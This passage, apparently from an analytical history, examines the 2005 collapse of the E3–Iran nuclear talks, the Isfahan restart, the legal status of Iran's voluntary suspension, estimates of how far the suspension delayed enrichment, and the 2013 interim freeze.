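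The Europeans did not agree, and Iran pressed for a limited restart at Isfahan under extra surveillance, as the first phase of its March package. In its August note, Iran complained that the E3 had misread this as an ultimatum. But the Paris Agreement named the Isfahan plant among those Iran had to stop, so the Europeans could hardly have seen the request as routine.

Around 10 May the three governments sent Iran a letter warning of "consequences if they restart conversion activities" and proposing a meeting, according to DW's *EU Warns Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2005). British Prime Minister Tony Blair said on 12 May that Britain would support referring any breach to the Security Council, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blair Backs U.N. Referral on Iran Nuclear Issue*.

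The three foreign ministers and Solana met Rouhani in Geneva on 25 May, the first meeting at that level for six months. The Europeans promised to present detailed proposals by the end of July or the beginning of August, while the Paris Agreement remained in force. Iran agreed to maintain the full suspension for about two more months, which gave it something like an end date for the first time. In his press statement, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office later published, Straw also repeated the European recognition of Iran's treaty rights and Iran's commitment not to seek nuclear weapons.

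Straw did not mention what Iran had said about the content of the offer. According to Mousavian's memoir, which openDemocracy cites, Rouhani warned the ministers three times that Iran would reject in advance any proposal that excluded enrichment. Iran's August note is consistent with this account. It records that Iran asked the Europeans in Geneva what guarantees they thought were needed for a gradual return to enrichment, and said it would not accept cessation or a long-term suspension instead of such guarantees. The Europeans therefore had two months to write an offer whose central demand Iran had already refused. They were due to present it around 3 August, when Khatami handed over to a new president.

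## The European offer and the restart at Isfahan, August 2005

Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the conservative mayor of Tehran, won Iran's presidential election on 24 June 2005, while the Europeans were still drafting the offer they had promised in Geneva. He took office in the first week of August, just as the offer arrived and Iran prepared to reopen its conversion plant at Isfahan. Ali Aghamohammadi of the Supreme National Security Council denied any link between the restart and the change of president. According to the Acronym Institute, he said on 2 August that Iran's top officials had decided unanimously, in the Supreme Leader's presence, to make 1 August an "unchangeable deadline". The timing partly supports his account, because Iran announced the restart while Khatami was still president and Rouhani still led the negotiations.

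### The note of 1 August

As the Europeans were finishing their offer, Iran sent the ministers a last proposal. Isfahan would start at low capacity under full monitoring, using imported yellowcake and exporting what it made. The two sides would keep negotiating a limited first phase at Natanz, or let the IAEA work out that phase's size and monitoring. In later talks they would match full operation of Natanz to the fuel needs of Iran's light-water reactors.

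The Europeans did not take this up. At the end of July they confirmed that their offer would arrive by 7 August, but Iran concluded from their letter that the offer would be "totally unacceptable". The two sides bargained over the date at the last minute. Agence Europe's *Teheran chooses trial of strength with Europe* quotes an Iranian account of a conversation with Solana, in which Iran told him that if the E3 wanted the restart postponed until the Sunday, they should withdraw a letter stating that they would not negotiate on enrichment. The two sides were less than a week apart on timing but no closer on enrichment.

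On 1 August Iran notified the IAEA that it would resume conversion at Isfahan that day, and asked inspectors to get ready. It said it would keep enrichment suspended and was prepared to continue negotiating. The IAEA replied the same day that it needed to install more surveillance equipment on some of the process lines and verify the yellowcake, which it could do the following week. It asked Iran to leave the seals in place and move no nuclear material until then. Iran put off the restart for a week.

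Douste-Blazy, the new French foreign minister, joined Fischer, Straw and Solana in a letter to Rouhani on 2 August. They wrote that a restart would "breach both the Paris Agreement and the IAEA Board of Governors' resolution" of November 2004, end the negotiations and leave them "no option but to pursue other courses of action", according to DW's *EU, US Warn Iran On Nukes Program* (2005). De Villepin, who had negotiated the Tehran statement and was now France's prime minister, said more bluntly that the Security Council would be called on if Iran refused to comply. In the full letter, which appears in the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 2 de agosto de 2005 recibida de las Misiones* (2005), the ministers and Solana also questioned why Iran needed the plant. Iran had no working nuclear power station and had already arranged Russian fuel for Bushehr.

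### What the Europeans offered

The E3 delivered their proposals on 5 August. Douste-Blazy called them "ambitious and generous", according to Al Bawaba's *Nuclear crisis* (2005). In the covering letter, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication en date du 8 août 2005 reçue des représentants permanents* (2005), the ministers offered to drop their request for a special Board meeting if Iran made clear that it would not restart the plant and would study the offer. Senior officials would then discuss the proposals in Paris on 31 August, and ministers would meet in New York during the UN General Assembly.

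The offer runs to about 30 pages and appears in full in the IAEA's *Communication dated 8 August 2005 received from the Resident Representatives* (2005). The Europeans' central demand was that Iran make "a binding commitment not to pursue fuel cycle activities" other than building and operating light-water reactors for power and research. Iran would have had to give up conversion and enrichment permanently, along with any plans for reprocessing. The Europeans also expected it to stop building the heavy water reactor at Arak. They offered to help find other uses for the plants and other work for the staff.

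Iran would also have had to:

- promise, in legally binding form, never to withdraw from the NPT, and keep all its nuclear facilities under safeguards "under all circumstances";
- ratify the Additional Protocol by the end of 2005, and let inspectors visit any site or interview any person they considered relevant;
- buy its reactor fuel abroad and return the spent fuel to the supplier as soon as it had cooled enough to travel.

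The pledge on withdrawal would have taken away an option that the treaty gives every member. Article X allows a state to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Europeans worried that Iran might build a complete fuel cycle legally, leave the treaty, and then be free to make weapons. *Raising the stakes* (Persbo 2005), a paper written for BASIC, notes that several observers had raised this possibility.

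Ministers would review the agreement every ten years, but could change it only if both sides explicitly agreed. Iran's fuel-cycle commitment therefore had no end date, and Iran would remain bound in 2015 if the Europeans were still dissatisfied. In Paris the E3 had stopped insisting on an "indefinite" suspension and dropped the demand that Iran "cease" its fuel work. The power to block changes at each review would have given them much the same result.

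In return, the Europeans made their most concrete promise on fuel. They would help set up a reserve large enough to supply Iran's power reactors for five years, in a third country acceptable to both sides. If a supplier failed to deliver, officials would meet to restore the supply, then look for another manufacturer, and as a last resort explore a new production line outside Iran. But this would apply only if the interruption had nothing to do with "proliferation or safeguards related concerns". That excluded the case Iran feared most, in which a supplier cut it off because of suspicions about its programme.

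The other nuclear promises were weaker. The E3 would not "impede" companies from bidding for nuclear contracts in Iran, except for work on the fuel cycle. In October 2004 they had offered to support Iran's efforts to acquire a light-water research reactor. Now they offered to send experts to determine what kind of research reactor Iran needed, and to make sure it faced no discriminatory obstacles in getting one.

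On security, both sides would restate the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. Britain and France would be "prepared to reaffirm" their 1995 assurance that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, unless one attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state. In January, Iran had asked the Europeans to reject any attack on its nuclear sites, but the offer included only the general pledge on force. The United States, the country Iran feared most, was not a party to the offer.

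The economic section consists mostly of plans to negotiate. The Europeans would work to conclude the trade agreement quickly and help Iran meet the rules of the World Trade Organization, which had by then agreed to open accession talks. They were prepared to declare Iran a long-term source of energy for Europe, as Iran had asked in March, and to discuss pipelines and the sale of passenger aircraft. They also offered to cooperate on railways, earthquake mapping and developing tourist resorts.

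### Iran's rejection and the European critics

Kharrazi, the outgoing foreign minister, said the next day that "the European proposal has no value". On 7 August the Foreign Ministry spokesman said one reason for the rejection was that the Europeans had not recognised Iran's right to enrich uranium, according to PBS News Hour's *Iran Rejects European Proposal to End Its Nuclear Effort* (2005). In its written reply, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *E3 Proposal to Iran, August 5, 2005* (2005), Iran called the offer "an insult on the Iranian nation" and demanded an apology.

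Some of the complaints in Iran's reply were justified. Iran described the offer as a longer version of the one it had rejected in October 2004, and the basic exchange was the same. Iran would end its fuel work in return for foreign fuel and closer economic ties. The main additions were the fuel reserve and the ten-year review. Iran was also right that the E3 wanted inspections beyond the Additional Protocol, which does not give inspectors unlimited access to places and people.

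Iran also complained that the Europeans never used the terms "objective guarantees", "firm guarantees" or "firm commitments", all of which came from the Paris Agreement. This was partly false. The preamble of the offer includes "objective guarantees", but the offer omits the other two terms, which described what Europe owed Iran.

Some Europeans also thought the offer was poor. Nine days before the E3 delivered it, an EU diplomat told Reuters that it was "a lot of gift wrapping around a pretty empty box". Ingram (2005), an analyst at BASIC, quoted the remark at the start of *Preliminary analysis of E3/EU proposal to Iran* and found the offer "vague on incentives and heavy on demands". He noted that the Europeans would not even let the fuel reserve be stored in Iran under safeguards. He thought the security assurances only repeated existing obligations and would mean little without the United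 States. He also thought cooperation against drugs and terrorism would benefit both sides anyway, so Iran would not see it as a concession in return for closing its plants. In his view, the demands seemed designed to fit American requirements.

Ingram thought some of the demands were reasonable. His main objection was to the ban on fuel-cycle work, and he thought the talks would be on firmer ground if the Europeans compromised on it. But he also found "the whiff of finality" in Iran's reply and suspected that Iran might have decided in advance to reject any offer that did not allow enrichment. In later evidence to a House of Commons committee (*Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Written Evidence*), he and his colleague Davis called parts of British policy self-defeating and urged the government to drop its preconditions for talks.

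The E3 could answer that they had sent a framework, not a finished agreement. They described its contents as possible elements and said they were open to any proposal that could lead to a satisfactory settlement. This explains why the European promises were vague, but the demands on Iran in the same document were quite specific.

Better incentives alone would probably not have been enough. In its note of 1 August, four days before it saw the offer, Iran wrote that "no incentive would be sufficient" to make it compromise on its right to all aspects of peaceful nuclear technology, and it called such offers "demeaning".

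### The restart and the Board's response

On 8 August, operators at Isfahan began feeding yellowcake into the first part of the process line, eight and a half months after Iran suspended conversion. The same day, Iran named Ali Larijani, a conservative former head of state broadcasting, to replace Rouhani as chief negotiator.

The seals on the rest of the plant stayed in place for another two days. On 10 August the IAEA (2005) confirmed that its surveillance equipment was fully working and that it had verified the yellowcake, and Iran removed the seals from the process lines and the stored UF4. The IAEA had approved this, according to DW's *Iran Cuts Seals on Nuclear Plant* (2005), and, as in June 2004, had little ground for refusing. Iran had not fully complied with the IAEA's request of 1 August, since it appears to have fed in the first yellowcake before inspectors had finished their preparations,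 but from 10 August the plant ran under full surveillance.

The Board had begun its special meeting on 9 August. ElBaradei told reporters that Iran was "unravelling the suspension", according to the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statements on Iran* (2005). Britain, speaking for the European Union (2005), accused Iran of "flagrant disregard for the Board's repeated calls" to suspend. It pointed out that Iran had restarted the plant before the two sides had discussed the offer. It asked the Board to express "the most serious concern" and to have ElBaradei report by about 20 August.

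Sirus Naseri replied for Iran in a statement published by Mehr News Agency as *Iran's Statement at IAEA Emergency Meeting* (2005). He said Iran could end its suspension "at any time of our choosing" but would maintain it at Natanz "for the present". He told the Board that Khamenei had issued a religious decree forbidding nuclear weapons, that Iran would never leave the NPT, and that it was ready to negotiate if the Europeans set no preconditions.

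In a resolution adopted by consensus on 11 August, the Board expressed "serious concern", urged Iran to restore the full suspension and let the IAEA put back the seals, and asked ElBaradei for a comprehensive report by 3 September. The resolution did not mention the Security Council. Russia, China and the non-aligned states opposed a referral, and Persbo counted 14 non-aligned votes on the Board, as many as the European Union, the United States, Canada and Australia had together.

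The E3 had to soften their text to get consensus. In the draft that the IAEA circulated on 10 August, they asked Iran to suspend "on the same voluntary basis" as before. The resolution published the next day changed this to "the same voluntary, non-legally binding basis". The Board thus urged Iran to close the plant while confirming that Iran had no legal duty to do so. It also added a reminder that ElBaradei had accounted for all of Iran's declared nuclear material and found that none had gone to prohibited uses.

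Naseri called the resolution "a vote of no-confidence" in the IAEA's own safeguards, because the Board had expressed concern about a plant that inspectors were watching. He told the Board that Iran would produce and supply nuclear fuel within a decade.

### Whether the restart was a breach

In November 2004 the E3 had recognised in Paris that the suspension was "not a legal obligation", and the Board had then called it "non-legally-binding". Iran argued in its note of 1 August that the Board therefore had no power under its Statute to demand a suspension or to penalise Iran for ending it. Iran wrote that "no wording by the Board" could turn a voluntary measure into "an essential element for anything".

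The Board had called the suspension essential only to settling the IAEA's open questions about Iran's past nuclear work. ElBaradei repeated on 11 August, according to another IAEA transcript, that the suspension was voluntary but still an important confidence-building measure because of that past work. The Board could say what it needed to be satisfied without ordering Iran to provide it. Iran was right that the word "essential" created no duty, but the Board could still consider the restart when judging how far to trust Iran.

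The Board's reasoning also had a weak point, because inspectors could investigate the source of the highly enriched uranium traces whether or not Isfahan was running. A halt in conversion would make other governments more willing to wait for the results, but it would not answer the inspectors' questions.

The E3's best argument was the Paris Agreement, in which Iran had promised to sustain the suspension "while negotiations proceed". Iran now wrote that negotiations were "not proceeding as called for", because the Europeans were only prolonging them to make the halt permanent. This relied on Naseri's 2004 reading of "proceed", under which talks had to make progress. But under a second clause, which the European Union quoted to the Board, sustaining the suspension is essential "while negotiations on a long-term agreement are under way". Talks can be under way without making progress, so this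 clause favours the European reading.

The timing also counts against Iran. In Geneva it had agreed to wait for an offer until the end of July or early August, and it acknowledged that timetable in its own note. It announced the restart on 1 August, before that period ended, and began feeding uranium into the plant three days after the offer arrived, although a date for discussing it had already been proposed. Iran could reply that the real negotiation had never begun, since the E3 refused to discuss any enrichment in Iran. That is a fair complaint about how the Europeans negotiated, but in Geneva they had promised to make proposals, not to accept enrichment. The better reading is that Iran broke its promise in the Paris Agreement.

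It was a political promise, however, and the only consequence the agreement provided for if Iran broke it was the end of the negotiations. In their letter of 2 August, the E3 claimed that a restart would also breach the Board's November resolution. This was hard to defend, because the Board had described the suspension in that resolution as non-binding and had made no direct request to Iran. Less than a week later, in the memorandum that the IAEA circulated to the Board, the E3 wrote more cautiously that a restart would be "inconsistent with" the suspension. According to RFE/RL, the European Commission interpreted the agreement as committing Iran to suspend indefinitely, but the negotiators had removed that word in 2004.

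Iran also repeated its claim that the IAEA had not originally counted conversion as enrichment-related. The claim was irrelevant by August 2005, because the Paris Agreement had expressly included conversion in the suspension.

A state's voluntary promise can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests, because it found that France had meant to commit itself. Iran had no legal duty because both sides had stated in writing that the suspension created none, not because the suspension was voluntary. It therefore makes little difference whether the Paris Agreement as a whole was a treaty, which is still legally unsettled.

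The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is studying agreements that are not legally binding. Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions to it in June 2026, all still provisional. According to the ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre, the Commission intends to help states tell such agreements apart from treaties, not to make them binding. AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that advises on international law, reports that the Commission's working group wants more legal certainty without losing the flexibility that makes these agreements useful. The E3 and Iran had used that flexibility in Paris, where Iran would not have accepted a binding halt.

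Both sides also claimed to be acting in good faith. Iran accused the Europeans of dragging out the talks in bad faith, while the French Foreign Ministry, in Iran Watch's *Statement by the Foreign Ministry Spokesperson on Iran's Announcement*, referred to the "good faith maintenance" of the suspension. Persbo applies a test from the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The test includes whether the parties were willing to consider each other's proposals, avoid preconditions and accept help from third parties.

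The E3 never explored Iran's March package, could not agree to bring in the IAEA, and treated a permanent halt as the only acceptable guarantee. Iran announced in advance that it would reject any offer that did not allow enrichment, then rejected the E3's offer within a day. Persbo concludes that both sides' inflexible preconditions made the talks meaningless, and that "the blame lies with both sides".

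A legal test is difficult to use here because, if the Paris Agreement created no legal duties, it may not have created a legal duty to negotiate in good faith. Iran could not easily maintain that its own promise to suspend was only political while the European promises given in exchange were legally binding.

Iran's claim to a right to enrich was a separate question. Persbo considers that the right had survived Iran's safeguards breaches, because nobody had shown that Iran had broken the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. He called it "most unfortunate" that the treaty does not suspend the right of a state that has extensively breached its safeguards. But a state can have the right to run a plant and still be bound by a promise to leave it idle for a time.

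Since November 2003 the E3 had resisted American pressure for a finding of non-compliance, and in return Iran had suspended its programme. The restart at Isfahan gave them less reason to resist, and Iran's earlier breaches were still on record. To prevent a referral, Naseri told the Board that the IAEA's Statute allows one only when a state has diverted nuclear material to prohibited purposes. But Article XII.C refers to non-compliance, a broader term, and under that article it did not matter that the suspension had been voluntary.

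On 24 September 2005 the Board found, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, that the breaches ElBaradei had described in November 2003 constituted non-compliance, but it did not yet refer Iran to the Security Council. In January 2006 Iran removed the seals at Natanz for what it called research. The Board voted on 4 February to report the case to the Council, and within days Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and resumed feeding UF6 into centrifuges. On 31 July 2006 the Council adopted Resolution 1696, with Russia and China in favour. Acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind states, the Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research and development, by 31 August.

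## What the suspension stopped and what went on

The voluntary suspension kept uranium out of Iran's centrifuges for 27 months. During that time, Iran finished its conversion plant at Isfahan, assembled several hundred more centrifuge rotors and began building a heavy water reactor. Iran had been feeding uranium into centrifuges again for more than five months when the Security Council demanded a suspension in July 2006. IAEA inspectors followed most of these activities separately, so each halt can be dated.

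| Activity | Stopped | Resumed | Position in late February 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running centrifuges with uranium | 12 November 2003 | 11 February 2006 | Cascade of 10 running, cascade of 20 under test |
| Assembling and testing centrifuges | April 2004; again on 22 November 2004 | 29 June 2004; January 2006 | Some rotor testing |
| Making centrifuge parts | Partly in April 2004; fully on 22 November 2004 | 29 June 2004; January 2006 | No longer under effective monitoring |
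| Conversion at Isfahan | 22 November 2004 | 8 August 2005 | About 85 tonnes of UF6 made since September 2005 |
| Building work at Natanz | November 2003 | By May 2005 | Equipment moving into the commercial plant |
| Heavy water project at Arak | Never | | Reactor building under construction |

### Centrifuges

The suspension worked best at the pilot plant at Natanz, where inspectors continued their monthly checks. The halt there outlasted the Paris Agreement. In November 2005, three months after the restart at Isfahan, the IAEA reported seeing nothing inconsistent with Iran's promise not to enrich.

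On 3 January 2006 Iran told the IAEA that it would resume research and development, which it had tried to exempt from both suspensions. A week later, with inspectors present, it removed the seals at Natanz and at two companies that worked on centrifuges. According to an IAEA statement, the seals had covered centrifuge components, the equipment for making and checking them, two cylinders of UF6, some of the pilot plant's process equipment, and stocks of high-strength aluminium and maraging steel, a very strong alloy suited to centrifuge rotors.

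Operators fed UF6 into a single centrifuge on 11 February and into a cascade of ten on 15 February. Going from one machine to ten had taken them eight weeks in 2003, so they had evidently kept their basic skills. But they were repeating the tests of summer 2003. The largest cascade mentioned in the IAEA's February report had 20 machines and was only undergoing vacuum tests, although Iran had nearly finished a cascade of 164 when the suspension began. Engineers were also substantially renovating the gas-handling system.

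The suspension did little to stop centrifuge assembly in its first year. Iran assembled more than a third of its 1,274 rotors while officially suspending all enrichment-related activities. Assembly stopped for only about eleven weeks, from April 2004 until Iran reversed the halt at the end of June.

The Paris Agreement stopped centrifuge assembly for nearly fourteen months. Inspectors were much better able to verify the halt because they had put the declared rotors, components, raw materials and equipment under seal or surveillance. They lost that control when Iran removed the seals. By late February 2006, the IAEA could effectively monitor Iran's centrifuge research only at the pilot plant, where its cameras and seals still covered the enrichment process.

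### Isfahan

Iran kept the conversion plant running, with interruptions, through the first year of the suspension, then stopped it for only eight and a half months.

On 22 November 2004 inspectors sealed the conversion plant so that operators could neither feed in new yellowcake nor make more UF6. A good deal of uranium was still inside as ammonium uranyl carbonate, an intermediate product, and the arrangement that Iran had described to ElBaradei allowed operators to turn it into UF4 to make it stable. They expected this to take about a month, but it took nearly three, until 18 February 2005. In April inspectors measured all the uranium at the plant and found less than 1 per cent unaccounted for, which the IAEA considered acceptable for a plant of that size.

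The whole campaign left Iran with 21 tonnes of uranium as UF4, one step short of centrifuge feed. That stock allowed a fast start in August 2005. By 29 August operators had used part of it to make roughly 10 tonnes of UF6 gas, containing about 6,800 kg of uranium. This was nearly three times what the plant had produced before the Paris halt. The new yellowcake they began feeding in on 8 August had not yet reached the UF4 stage. The Europeans had let Iran stabilise the material, which was a sensible safety measure but also left Iran with a store of nearly finished product.

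Iran began a second uranium conversion campaign on 16 November 2005. Between September 2005 and late February 2006, it made about 85 tonnes of UF6, compared with the 3.5 tonnes it had when the suspension agreed in Paris took effect. All of this UF6 stayed under IAEA seals or surveillance.

### Construction and heavy water

In November 2003 Iran promised to suspend all activities on the Natanz site, and according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), it stopped building the commercial plant that year. But neither Iran's narrower note of December 2003 nor the list in the Paris Agreement mentions buildings. On 9 May 2005 inspectors saw construction under way in one of the plant's underground cascade halls and in the ventilation building above it. Iran said this was civil construction that its suspension did not cover, and the work continued.

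The Paris text suspended "all" enrichment-related activities, which would seem to include preparing a hall for centrifuges. Still, Iran's reading had some basis, because the list named the installation of centrifuges but not the preparation of a place to put them. By February 2006 workers were moving process tanks and an autoclave (a heated vessel that turns solid UF6 into gas) into the commercial plant.

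Other projects were clearly outside the agreements. In 2004 Iran started building a factory at Isfahan to make reactor fuel, and it began mining uranium at Gchine, near the Gulf coast, where the mill had produced 40 to 50 kg of yellowcake by July. Tunnelling was under way at the Isfahan conversion site in December 2004, a few weeks after the Paris Agreement. Iran was free to dig, but it should have given the IAEA the design information when it decided to dig. The IAEA recorded the delay as another reporting failure.

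Iran had not begun to build its heavy water reactor at Arak by July 2004, a month after the Board first asked it to reconsider the project. Inspectors visiting in March 2005 found that work on the reactor building had started. The plant that was to supply the heavy water was already being tested and brought into service. Iran thus began building the reactor while its negotiators were discussing the light-water reactor that the Europeans had offered instead. Work was still going on in February 2006. Iran's declared timetable is confusing, because the IAEA gave 2014 as the planned start of operation in its September 2005 report, then reported in February 2006 that Iran would probably "postpone" it to 2011.

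### Rouhani's speech

In the speech that describes his bargaining with the ministers in Tehran, Rouhani told Iranian officials that the suspension had done the programme little harm. Iran had "only agreed to suspend activities" where it "did not have technical problems", he said, according to the translated excerpts in The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*. He said that during the talks with the Europeans, Iran was installing equipment at Isfahan but still had a long way to go. "By creating a calm environment," he said, "we were able to complete the work in Esfahan."

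Opponents of negotiating with Iran have good reason to quote these sentences, but what the sentences prove depends on when Rouhani said them. He almost certainly gave the speech during Ramadan 2004, between 15 October and 14 November, as Kane (2006) concluded in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran* from the dates Rouhani mentions. The Iran Primer places it in mid-2005, shortly before he left his post. But Rouhani breaks off so that his listeners can pray and end the day's fast, he refers to the events of June 2004, and the journal that printed the speech is dated 30 September 2005, before Ramadan began that year. He was therefore describing the suspension agreed in Tehran, which Iran had interpreted as excluding conversion. The later Paris Agreement did include conversion, and Iran stopped converting uranium.

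Rouhani's audience was the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council, which sets policy on education and culture, with President Khatami present. Kane, a non-proliferation specialist, reads the speech as a defence of the negotiations to Iranian policy makers. She notes that Rouhani did not say that the programme was exclusively peaceful or that the suspension was temporary, though he regularly told Western journalists both. By the time the speech appeared in print, in a journal that he edited, Ahmadinejad's government had replaced him and was criticising his approach, which gave him a second reason to defend himself. An official in that position would be inclined to exaggerate what Iran had gained. But he was speaking to insiders who could check some of his claims, and he had less need to reassure foreigners.

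The inspectors' figures support his claim that Iran largely completed Isfahan during the talks. Iran began testing the plant in March 2004, and in October that year it was still installing the equipment that makes fluorine for the last conversion step. His claim that the calm made this possible is harder to confirm. Iran had begun building the plant in the late 1990s and had declared it to the IAEA in 2000, so it would probably have finished it anyway unless sanctions or an attack had stopped the work. The E3 had made both less likely by keeping the case out of the Security Council.

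Iran had never run a full cascade of 164 machines with uranium, so Rouhani was wrong to suggest that it had suspended only work it had already mastered. According to the IAEA's November 2005 report, Iran said it had held up to ten meetings with its black-market suppliers in the late 1990s about the poor quality of many centrifuge components and technical problems in running the machines. Rouhani himself told the council that Iran had "not yet completely developed" its ability to make fuel, and called this its main problem.

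He also claimed that Iran had about 150 centrifuges when the talks began and now had about 500 "ready and operational". No centrifuge was operating in the autumn of 2004, and his numbers do not match the IAEA's count of rotors at either date, though he may have meant complete machines. He was more accurate in forecasting that Iran could enrich uranium to 3.5 per cent within a few months of ending the suspension. Ahmadinejad announced that level on 11 April 2006, two months after Iran resumed feeding gas into centrifuges.

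Kane thinks the speech confirms the suspicion that Iran negotiated mainly to gain time. Rouhani did say that Iran needed time to complete its fuel cycle, after which other countries would have to accept it, as they had accepted Brazil's. But he also called an agreement that let Iran enrich "very desirable" and thought it had a chance, and time was useful to him for either outcome. The speech is good evidence of what Iran's leaders hoped to gain from the suspension, but the inspectors' reports are a better source on what Iran gave up.

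### How much enrichment the machines could have done

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The amount depends on how much product a plant makes, how rich it is, and how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste, known as tails. The formula is:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the weights in kilograms of the product, the waste and the natural uranium fed in, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The function V gives the value of one kilogram at a given share x:

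V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Producing 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the tails, takes roughly 4,800 SWU. The product contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235, a little less than the 25 kg the IAEA uses as its measure for one bomb. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. Because the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, the plant needs F = 25 × (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3), or about 5,460 kg of natural uranium, and leaves about 5,430 kg of waste. The SWU figure comes from the formula, using V values of 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed.

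How long that takes depends on each centrifuge's output, and two published sets of figures imply very different answers. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2005 that 3,000 machines could make two to three tonnes of reactor fuel material a year. If the lower figure refers to uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent, it implies about 3 SWU per machine per year.

The low figure comes from Iran's performance after the restart. UN News' *Iran continues nuclear enrichment in breach of Security Council call, UN reports* (2007) cites IAEA figures showing that two 164-machine cascades processed about 66 kg of UF6 between 2 November 2006 and 17 February 2007. Even if all of that gas had become 5 per cent product and 0.3 per cent tails, each machine would have delivered only about 0.3 SWU per year. Operators were feeding in very little gas, so this figure reflects the plant's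 inexperience rather than the machines' best possible performance.

| Output per machine | Time for 164 machines to do 4,800 SWU | Time for 1,274 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 SWU a year | About 10 years | About 15 months |
| 0.3 SWU a year | About 98 years | About 12½ years |

The single cascade that Iran shut down in 2003 was therefore useful for learning, but it was no short route to a bomb. The 1,274 rotors look much more dangerous only if one treats them as working centrifuges. A complete machine also needs a casing, bearings and a motor, and engineers must then connect the machines into cascades and keep them running under vacuum. According to RFE/RL, an IAEA official reported in April 2007 that Iran had about 1,300 centrifuges in eight cascades at Natanz, two and a half years after it had assembled roughly that many rotors. Even installed machines may stand idle. The IAEA (2011) counted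 54 cascades in the commercial plant that November, and Iran said it was feeding 37 of them.

The machines would also have needed about 8 tonnes of UF6 gas to produce the 25 kg in the example. In November 2004 Iran had 3.5 tonnes from Isfahan and about one tonne imported in 1991, little more than half of that amount. It passed 8 tonnes within weeks of restarting Isfahan, and the 85 tonnes it had in February 2006 would have been enough for nine or ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

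### How long the delay was

Iran's engineers lost 27 months of practice in running cascades. The IAEA reported in November 2004 that the commercial plant was due to start receiving centrifuges early in 2005, once tests at the pilot plant had confirmed the design. By February 2006, Iran was planning to start installing the first 3,000 in the last quarter of that year, a delay of about 21 months.

The pace after the restart also suggests that the suspension caused a substantial delay. Islamweb's *Iran Resumes Enrichment Despite Global Warnings*, a reposted news story, includes an estimate that going from a few centrifuges to a chain of 164 takes several months. Iran took about fourteen months to go from one centrifuge to roughly 1,300. If it had moved at the same speed from November 2003, it would have reached that number early in 2005.

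The delay may have been shorter than 27 months, because the supply of gas limited what Iran could have done in 2004. At 3 SWU per machine a year, the tonne of imported UF6 would have lasted one cascade of 164 machines about ten months, and the 1,000 machines planned for the pilot plant less than two. Iran could not have enriched much uranium until Isfahan began producing gas in quantity that autumn. If gas was the main obstacle, the suspension held back larger-scale enrichment by about 15 months, from November 2004 to February 2006. If experience with the machines mattered more, the delay was closer to 27 months, since engineers could have spent 2004 learning on the gas they had. The slow start of 2006 and 2007, when Iran had plenty of gas and used very little, favours the longer estimate.

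Both figures assume that Iran would otherwise have kept to its plans, which it often failed to do. The fuel factory at Isfahan, which no suspension covered, was due to open in 2007, but by October 2005 Iran expected to postpone the opening. The suspension also gave Iran time to prepare. The rotors it assembled in 2004 and the UF4 it stored at Isfahan were available when it restarted, and may have helped it recover some of the lost time. The inspectors' figures are not enough to estimate how much.

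It is hard to say what Iran would have done if it had refused to suspend enrichment in October 2003. The IAEA Board might have referred the case to the UN Security Council that November, and sanctions or the threat of force could have slowed the programme more than the suspension did. They could also have led Iran to expel inspectors and speed up the programme.

These estimates apply only to the sites inspectors could see. In February 2006 the IAEA still could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. One of its doubts concerned the more advanced P-2 centrifuge. Iran said it had received the drawings around 1995 and done nothing with them until 2002, but offered no documents to prove this.

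## The interim freeze of 2013 and the halts discussed in 2025 and 2026

Iran did not comply with the Security Council's demand of July 2006. By November 2013 it had installed 15,420 first-generation centrifuges at the commercial plant at Natanz and opened a second enrichment plant at Fordow. That month, in Geneva, it agreed to freeze parts of the programme while it negotiated a lasting settlement with the E3, the United States, Russia and China. The agreement, the *Joint Plan of Action* (E3+3 and Iran, 2013), took effect on 20 January 2014 and held until the nuclear agreement of July 2015 replaced it.

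### What Iran capped and what it kept running

The six powers did not ask Iran to stop enriching uranium. Under the plan, Iran would:

- enrich no uranium above 5 per cent;
- dilute half of its gas enriched to 20 per cent, and turn the other half into oxide to fuel a research reactor in Tehran;
- install no more centrifuges at Natanz or Fordow, and feed no gas into those that were installed but idle;
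- make new centrifuges only to replace damaged ones;
- open no new enrichment site and build no reprocessing plant;
- neither start up the Arak reactor nor make more fuel for it.

Enrichment to 5 per cent continued throughout the freeze. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014), Iran was feeding 54 of its 90 first-generation cascades at Natanz and 4 of the 16 at Fordow. Together these cascades held roughly 10,000 centrifuges. Engineers also kept testing newer models, on the condition that they accumulated no enriched uranium, which they met by mixing the product back into the waste at the end of each test.

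The 20 per cent gas mattered most because it was closest to weapons-grade. For every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant that had reached 20 per cent would have only 27 left to remove to reach 90 per cent, compared with about 130 at 5 per cent. On 20 January 2014 Iran had 209.1 kg of this gas, which contained up to 28 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the amount the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one bomb. By 20 July Iran had diluted 108.4 kg and fed 100 kg into the process for converting it to oxide, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2014). The remaining 0.7 kg was reference material and samples.

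Iran kept enriching uranium to 20 per cent until the day the freeze began, much as it had kept the Isfahan plant running before the Paris halt. This time it gained little, because it had to dilute or convert the whole stock, including the latest production.

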